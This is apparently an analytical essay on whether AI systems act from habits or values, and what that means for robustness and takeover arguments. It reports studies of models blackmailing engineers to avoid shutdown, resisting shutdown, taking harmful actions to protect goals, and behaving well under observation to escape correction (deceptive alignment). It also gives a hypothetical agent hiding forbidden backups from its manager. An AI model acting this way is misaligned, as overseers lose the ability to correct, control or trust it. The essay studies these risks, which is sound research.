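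The same problem affects a test in which the instruction silently changed after 15 quarters from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept seeking profit, but they may not have registered the change, like the rats that had not yet tasted the devalued food again. Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

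An agent may also be pursuing another goal that is still active. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, for instance through an email about pensioners who would suffer from low returns. Developers train models to be helpful, so an agent that gives in to this pressure may be acting on a goal it learned in training.

Menon and colleagues gave an agent one goal in its standing instructions and the opposite goal in the user's next message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the standing instructions, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. The Gemini models seem to have given the user's request priority. They had switched goals without trouble when the standing instructions changed, so neither an inability to switch goals nor an old routine explains their behavior well.

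### What preference training changes inside a model

The weights stayed fixed in the drift experiments, but training changes them. Training might only strengthen a model's tendency to respond in a certain way, or it might also create an internal estimate of how good the response is. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

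Jiang and colleagues used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 in reply. They took the first paragraph the player wrote after working out the rule, and subtracted the model's average internal activity before the point where the paragraph meets the rule from the average after it. They call the resulting direction in the model's activity the value axis.

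The axis seems to track whether the model is on course to succeed. Activity along it was higher when Qwen wrote that its answer to a competition maths problem was correct, and dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. The model changed its approach less often when the experimenters increased activity along the axis, and more often when they decreased it.

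The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Their method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It doesn't require the model to estimate the value of anything. After training, the copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which that word scored highest on the value axis also rose, from 21% to 36.2%.

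The effect extended to unrelated work. Models that had to use their preferred word in variable names wrote code with fewer comments. Qwen also wrote fewer comments when the experimenters pushed its activity up the axis.

The change on the axis suggests that preference training altered something besides the response, which matters for whether trained behaviour is value-free. If training had only strengthened the response, the models should have chosen "grapefruit" more often without any change on the axis.

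This doesn't show that the models valued the word. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as confidence in the model's own course, not as the desirability of the word. In ten of the models, they also measured the word's score in the user's list, before the model had answered. Training barely changed how often the word scored highest there (from 19.3% to 20.2%), and raising its score in the list did not make the original model choose it more often. The trained models also chose their word far more often than it scored highest on the axis, so a high score cannot cause most of the choices.

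After Jiang and colleagues trained the model on correct answers to school maths problems, new answers of the same kind also scored higher on the axis, although this training involved no preferences or rewards. Greater skill could explain the increase, but so could familiarity, just as someone who has recited a poem a hundred times will recite it confidently whether or not they like it.

A second direction in the model's activity looks more like value. Jiang and colleagues found it by comparing paragraphs written just before and just after the first +1, and they interpret it as a sign of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win approval. Preference training raised the chosen word's score on this direction both in the user's list and in the answer. Artificially raising the word's score in the list made the original model choose it 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%.

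This is better evidence against a purely value-free account, though the effect on choice is small. It also fits a cached value more naturally than a terminal value, because the model could value a word that usually wins approval without valuing it for its own sake. One could tell the trained model that "grapefruit" now loses points, then see whether the word's score falls and whether the model stops choosing it.

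### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

A habit should depend on situations like those in which the agent learned it, while a value should also affect what the agent does in unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's research on how alignment training generalises offers a rough way to compare the two, although it doesn't study habits. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines fictional dilemmas in which some earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. It reports that Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of cases.

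Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of blackmail only from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same responses brought it down to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

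Training was more successful with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. A learned response to the test situation can't explain the improvement, because in the advice examples the user faced the dilemma, not the model. The model may have acquired something more like a value, or a better understanding of what its developers wanted.

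But the model may also have acquired a very general habit of thinking through the ethics whenever it faces a dilemma, and the reasoning it wrote would then influence what it did next. A change in behaviour across many situations therefore doesn't prove that the model has acquired a value, since the cue for a habit can be broad.

Results this broad may not be typical. Alignment training may sometimes change behaviour only in contexts close to the training examples, as the training on cases like the test seems to have done. Training that mostly produced habits would be expected to have this narrow effect, but there can be other causes. For example, a model that is honest in customer service but makes things up in fiction may be responding to the fact that fiction calls for invention. Showing that its honesty with customers was a habit would require evidence that it still gave honest answers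 when no reason for honesty remained, for instance in a game where both players had agreed to bluff.

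## Whether the difference affects how robustly an AI pursues something

An agent can be stubborn in one way and easily put off in another. For example, a man who has given up whisky may still reach for the bottle at six every evening out of habit, but not walk to the shop if the cupboard is empty. So it helps to separate the meanings of "firmly" before asking whether an AI system holds on to its values more firmly than to its habits. It could mean that the system carries on when the outcome has become worthless, carries on in situations it has never met, finds new means when something blocks the old ones, resists people who try to correct it, or acts as before after thinking about its own conduct.

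### Five kinds of robustness

| What happens | Habit | Instrumental value | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome becomes worthless | Continues until bad experience or deliberate control interrupts it | Fades once the agent knows | Continues, if the agent values the activity itself |
| The situation is new | Weak, unless the old cue is present | Continues where the means still works | Continues wherever the agent recognises what it values |
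| The usual means fails | Weak | Strong, though the agent may switch to a different activity | Strong |
| People try to correct it | May fade slowly, but the agent has no reason to protect it | The agent has a reason to resist if the correction threatens its end | The agent has a reason to resist |
| The agent thinks about it | Unclear, because the agent may drop it or adopt it as a goal | Continues if the agent still finds it useful | Usually continues, though the agent may reinterpret it |

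The table leaves out how strongly something is valued, which matters as much as the kind of value it is. Someone who mildly enjoys crosswords for their own sake will give up if the newspaper arrives without one, but she may cross the city for something she values only as a means to a goal she cares about a lot.

Experiments with people support the contrast between the first and third rows. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which hungry people practised choosing carrots until it became a habit, then kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms. An indirect measure of how much they liked each food did not predict who would persist. In another study, experimenters subtly prompted some people to think about achievement before a task in which the right answers changed without warning. Those people adjusted, while the others kept giving answers that no longer worked.

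Language models also continue trained behaviour when somebody asks them to stop. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on eight kinds of instruction that conflict with conventions they learned in training, and calls their tendency to fall back on those conventions "cognitive inertia". *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode switched off, still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of answers to open-ended questions.

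This looks like a habit, but the reasoning was still useful. When stricter instructions made five models more likely to give only an answer, their accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on average. A model that aims to answer correctly has a reason to keep reasoning, so the experiment did not make the outcome worthless.

Habits and values differ most in how an agent might respond to correction. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that an agent with desires about the distant future will normally want to keep those desires. In the essay's example, a man in the middle of a long project to prevent nuclear war refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because he would stop working on the project. An AI system could protect its desires by avoiding situations in which training would change them, much as some people never try a cigarette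 because they don't want to start wanting one.

A habit gives an agent no such reason to resist change. Someone who says "um" too often doesn't skip a public speaking class so they can keep saying it. The essay also treats resistance to change as a strong default, not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older. A habit can still be hard to remove, because retraining may leave out some of the situations that trigger it.

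### An agent that keeps saving backups

Suppose a software agent maintains the booking system for a chain of campsites. During training, its developers rewarded it for copying the whole project to a storage drive after every change. The company then installs a system that records each version automatically, and the manager tells the agent that its backups are now useless. The agent keeps making them, and then an administrator locks the drive.

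If the agent has a habit, finishing a change triggers the command that makes the copy. The command fails because the drive is locked, and the agent moves on to its next task without looking for anywhere else to put the copy. After the next change, it tries the same command on the same drive.

The agent may instead value the copies instrumentally, because it wants to protect the campsites' data and doubts that the new system works. Suppose it would accept a delay of 500 minutes to avoid losing a change, and thinks the new system will lose one change in a hundred. A copy is worth 500 × 0.01 = 5 minutes to it. Using another available drive takes two minutes, so the agent does that. But other evidence that the data is safe would also satisfy it. If it successfully restores some old versions and lowers its estimate to one loss in a thousand, a copy is worth only half a minute, and it stops making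 them.

An agent with a terminal value might also accept a five-minute delay to make a copy, but because it values the copy itself. It too would use the other drive. Testing the new system would not change its behavior, and it would go on making copies even if it were certain nobody would ever need one.

If an agent finds the other drive, that is evidence against a simple habit, and Allport thought that a living motive overcomes obstacles. But giving up is only weak evidence against a value, because neither of the agents that value copies would use the other drive if doing so took ten minutes.

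An agent with only habits might also find the other drive. Software agents learn to treat error messages as problems to solve, so a message that the drive is locked could trigger another habit, such as searching for more storage. To test this, a researcher could block a different pointless step, such as a spelling check on the agent's notes, and see whether the agent works as hard to get around the block. The researcher could also make the locked drive appear to accept each copy and then discard it. An agent that only fixes errors would carry on as usual because it would see no error message, while an agent that wanted the copies to exist would have a reason to check for them, though it might not think to.

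Now suppose the manager forbids the agent to save copies anywhere. An agent with a habit may break this rule, but it will probably do so openly, by running the old command. An agent that values copies may obey because it cares more about following the manager's instructions. If it cares more about the copies, it has a reason to hide them, or to stop making them until nobody is watching.

### What arguments about AI takeover assume

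In one argument about AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people would reject come to make the most important decisions. A central step is that these systems behave well under observation in order to pursue something else later. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes an early version. It considers a case where training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The model's objective could differ from the one its developers intended, and a model that understood this might behave well during training so that its developers would not change it. This is known as deceptive alignment. In a later scenario by Ajeya Cotra, a model learns to value reward and seizes control to secure more of it.

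In 2022, Alex Turner questioned the assumption that a model would come to want reward. He argued that reward shapes a model's behaviour during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded action, and that the model need not seek reward. Rewarding the campsite agent for backups makes it more likely to save backups. This doesn't imply that the agent wants reward or, one could add, that it wants backups.

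*Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines the other assumptions about a model's goals behind these arguments. It begins with a rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If an experimenter puts the rat six steps away, it might take three steps and paw the air. If it instead walks to the lever, we can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it is trying to get food.

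The essay uses two properties to decide whether a system has goals. A system is internally coherent if, in a given range of situations, its parts work towards the same end. An ant with a certain parasite isn't coherent over a whole day, because it looks for food like any other ant, but each night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it. A system is behaviourally flexible if it can get round obstacles to its end. A cactus is coherent but inflexible, since its spines serve to keep animals away but it grows them even in a greenhouse. A habit is similarly inflexible, because it may have served a purpose where it developed but continues where it serves none.

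The essay predicts that future AI systems will have both properties, because useful assistants need them. It argues that the takeover stories also require what it calls consequentialist planning. In this kind of planning, a system's preferences about outcomes stay the same across situations and extend beyond the current training episode, and the system chooses its actions mainly because it expects them to bring those outcomes about.

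An assistant could plan very well without meeting this condition. It might arrange a conference on Monday and look for a fault in a pump on Tuesday, overcoming obstacles each time. It would pursue some outcome in each task, but no single outcome across all of them.

This assistant plans within each task, so it has more than habits. But what lasts between tasks may be something like a habit of adopting whatever goal the user supplies. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes current models as selecting their goals in this habitual way. If that is right, a model can pursue a task very robustly without keeping that goal after the task ends. An agent with only triggered responses would be even less dangerous, because it could not devise a new plan if someone stopped it.

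A commenter on the takeover essay objected that harmlessness, which developers try to train into every model, is already a lasting preference about the future. The reply was that a model might use harmlessness to filter the plans it considers without trying to bring about a harmless world. The commenter doubted that the two differ much, since either way the model favours less harmful plans. The difference does matter for robustness, though. Either would stop the campsite agent from deleting a customer's booking, but a preference for a harmless world would also give it a reason to interfere with other people's work.

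The essay also considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that any highly capable system must search for outcomes that score well by some consistent standard. It answers that one can always find a formula that fits a system's behaviour afterwards, but this doesn't show the system uses a fixed formula to choose. For example, I could be described as maximising the number of times I do what I do. That answer seems right, but it leaves open whether training on very long tasks will favour systems with lasting goals.

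Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently models fail by giving them the same task many times. They split the error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. Total error is bias² + variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share that comes from variance. Suppose an agent should set a thermostat to 20 degrees but sets it to 21 half the time and 25 the other half. Its average is 23, so bias² is 9, variance is 4, and error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

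Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, programming and safety, and found that the models' errors generally became less coherent the longer they reasoned or acted. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the size of these models increased, they got better at identifying the goal faster than they got better at pursuing it consistently. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

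This is some evidence against the takeover stories, but it doesn't distinguish habits from values. If the campsite agent saves a useless backup after every change, its error is consistent whether or not it values backups. An agent with a fixed goal could also fail erratically because its task is hard. Hägele and colleagues also accept that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing.

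*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a reason to think that rewarding the wrong thing would matter more as training continued. It concerns a hypothetical AI system, modelled on the brain, with a separate process for updating its desires. The longer this process runs, the more closely the system's desires match the reward, including any mistakes in how developers defined the reward. So Turner may be right that a model need not seek reward, even if enough training of this kind pushes it to do so. The argument may not apply to language models, because they have no separate component for desires.

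### Harm without a lasting value

An agent that carries nothing from one session to the next, not even a goal, might still try to stay switched on and gain resources in every session, because it could work out afresh each time that both would help with almost any task. Over many sessions it would seem to value these things for their own sake, although it valued them only as means.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown in a test devised by Palisade Research. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task, and the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. If the model had valued survival as an end in itself, the resistance should not have vanished so easily. Habit doesn't explain the result well either, since changing the stated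 priorities was enough to change the behaviour.

A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* suggested, less reassuringly, that the model might still recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals, but not consider this a strong enough reason to disobey an explicit instruction. It might then decide differently when more was at stake. Someone more optimistic could reply that if developers can set a model's goal in each session, they can also tell it which limits come before that goal. The disagreement is then about whether models will keep to those limits when doing so means failing at the task.

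In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) made models choose between taking a harmful action to preserve an assigned goal and refusing, which meant losing the goal. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm had additive effects on the model's preference, so making the goal more important shifted the preference by a similar amount whether the harm was mild or severe. A sufficiently important goal could therefore outweigh even a severe harm, though the pattern may not hold at such extremes. The model doesn't need to have cared about the goal before the session began.

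A goal can also persist in text outside the model. Another commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines a page with a typo that leads one copy of a model to pursue a single outcome regardless of the consequences. That copy then gives the page to other copies, which spreads the goal. Trading patterns spread in a similar way in the drift experiments, when models took over one another's records.

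Habits can do serious damage even when an AI isn't robustly pursuing a goal. An agent that habitually clears out old files when a disk is nearly full could delete a hospital's only copy of its patients' scans, whether or not it values an empty disk. If thousands of copies of the model have the same habit, they could all make the same mistake on the same day.

The difference matters to people trying to prevent a second accident. If the agent deletes files out of habit, they can remove the cue or lock the files, and the agent won't look for another way in. If it wants the files gone, they have to consider every route it could find.

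*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a capable system with the wrong objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it. An AI's honest answer could therefore come from habit, from valuing honesty, or from wanting to keep its developers' trust. An AI that is honest only out of habit might fail to be honest in an unfamiliar situation, and one that is honest for some other purpose might stop as soon as honesty was no longer useful.

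### Whether habits stay habits

People often explain their habits as the result of something they felt or wanted. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports an online experiment on helping behaviour, with 809 adults, and a study of 112 American students' everyday coffee drinking. The strength of people's habits predicted their behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but people emphasised the inner states when they explained their behaviour.

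Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that explaining an action after the fact can change what a person wants. Someone acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. Cushman thinks this is useful because it lets planning draw on what habits, instincts and social norms have already captured. For example, a woman who has always walked home the long way might decide that she wants to avoid a certain underpass, and then ask a taxi driver to avoid it too. Her new desire applies to routes that the habit didn't cover. But if she took the long way only because a shop she liked used to be there, she has invented a desire that does her no good.

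*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes how an AI system might go through a similar change. Its example is a future model called SuperClaude that behaves well, works on long tasks and remembers some of its conclusions. While comparing reviews of a product, the model finishes one step and asks what the step was for. It finds that the step served another step, and ultimately the user's request. Training has taught it to check the purpose of each step, so it may then ask why it follows users' requests at all. The essay calls this a shift from habitual to goal-directed control.

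The model might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest as its developers intended. But it might decide that helping means acting on any suggestion in its record, including its own, and that it therefore needs no users. It might decide that preventing harm requires forcing people to be safe. Or it might notice that it has many small tendencies that apply in different situations, and try to combine them into one goal. Once it realised that its goals compete for time and could change, it would have a reason to protect the ones it considered most important.

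The campsite agent could reach such a point while reading its own log. It sees that it has tried to save a copy after every change, despite the manager's message. It may conclude that the copying is left over from training and start skipping it, or it may write in its memory, "I care about preserving work." In the next session, it would then read this note and look for storage before doing anything else. The administrator could have stopped the original behaviour by locking one drive, but the agent now has a goal it can pursue in new ways. Deleting the note would test whether the goal is stored there. If the agent stopped searching for storage but still ran the old command, the habit would have outlasted the goal.

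There is little direct evidence that this happens. The 2025 essay reports finding no experiments on how a model's reasoning about its top-level goals affects it. It describes one long conversation in which Claude Opus 4.1 produced many of the same arguments and raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. But the model needed a lot of prompting, and the questions explicitly included many of the concerns.

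*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training a response can also instil something broader. Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten open-weight models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but rarely named it. The models then chose among six replies to other kinds of question, such as how to explain an event or cope with it. They chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%.

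Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect, and a general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies could not fully explain it. The change also affected unrelated work. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on reactions that reflected a belief in being incapable were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" as models trained on reactions that reflected the opposite belief.

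If training on reactions had only linked particular situations to particular words, the effect should not have spread so far. Rewarding the campsite agent for writing "better save this, just in case" might therefore make it more cautious about everything. But a belief about oneself is not a terminal value, and these models changed through training, not by thinking about what they had done.

One commenter objects to the essay on reasoning about goals, arguing that thinking about a goal need not change it. The commenter compares the goal of following instructions to thirst. People can understand why they get thirsty and wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop. Developers have used an enormous amount of computing power to train models to follow instructions, so this tendency may be just as hard to reason away. The comparison is a good reason to expect the tendency to persist, but it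 is weaker evidence against a new goal developing alongside it, since a thirsty person can still decide to fast.

The model might also conclude that it has no overall goal and doesn't need one. The essay argues that this is possible but unlikely to last, because a user would eventually ask the model to pursue something to the best of its ability, and the model might decide that this required making the goal permanent. That inference seems hasty. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that many goals, such as baking bread or winning a particular game of chess, have a natural end. A model that understood a request for bread would stop when the bread was ready.

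Developers could try to prevent the change through training or by monitoring what a model writes as it reasons. Training on long tasks already discourages a model from switching goals halfway through, because switching makes it fail the task. But the same training rewards the model for working out what its instructions really mean, which is close to the reasoning the essay warns about. Monitoring could catch a note like the campsite agent's if the model wrote its reasoning down and the monitor understood why the note mattered. According to the essay, such measures would probably delay the problem more than prevent it.

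Some behaviour also seems to survive repeated self-revision without becoming a stated value. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) let models change themselves over many rounds and recorded the values they expressed. All the models showed a concern for safety in their behaviour, and Grok, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 also expressed it as a value. The Claude models instead expressed it as a guardrail on how they operated, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not name it as a value in any of its nine runs. This counts against the idea that a model will turn every lasting tendency into a goal once it can revise itself.

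The stated values were also very stable, but their stability is harder to interpret. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blind judge could not tell apart. It may have kept its values because it never seriously reconsidered them.
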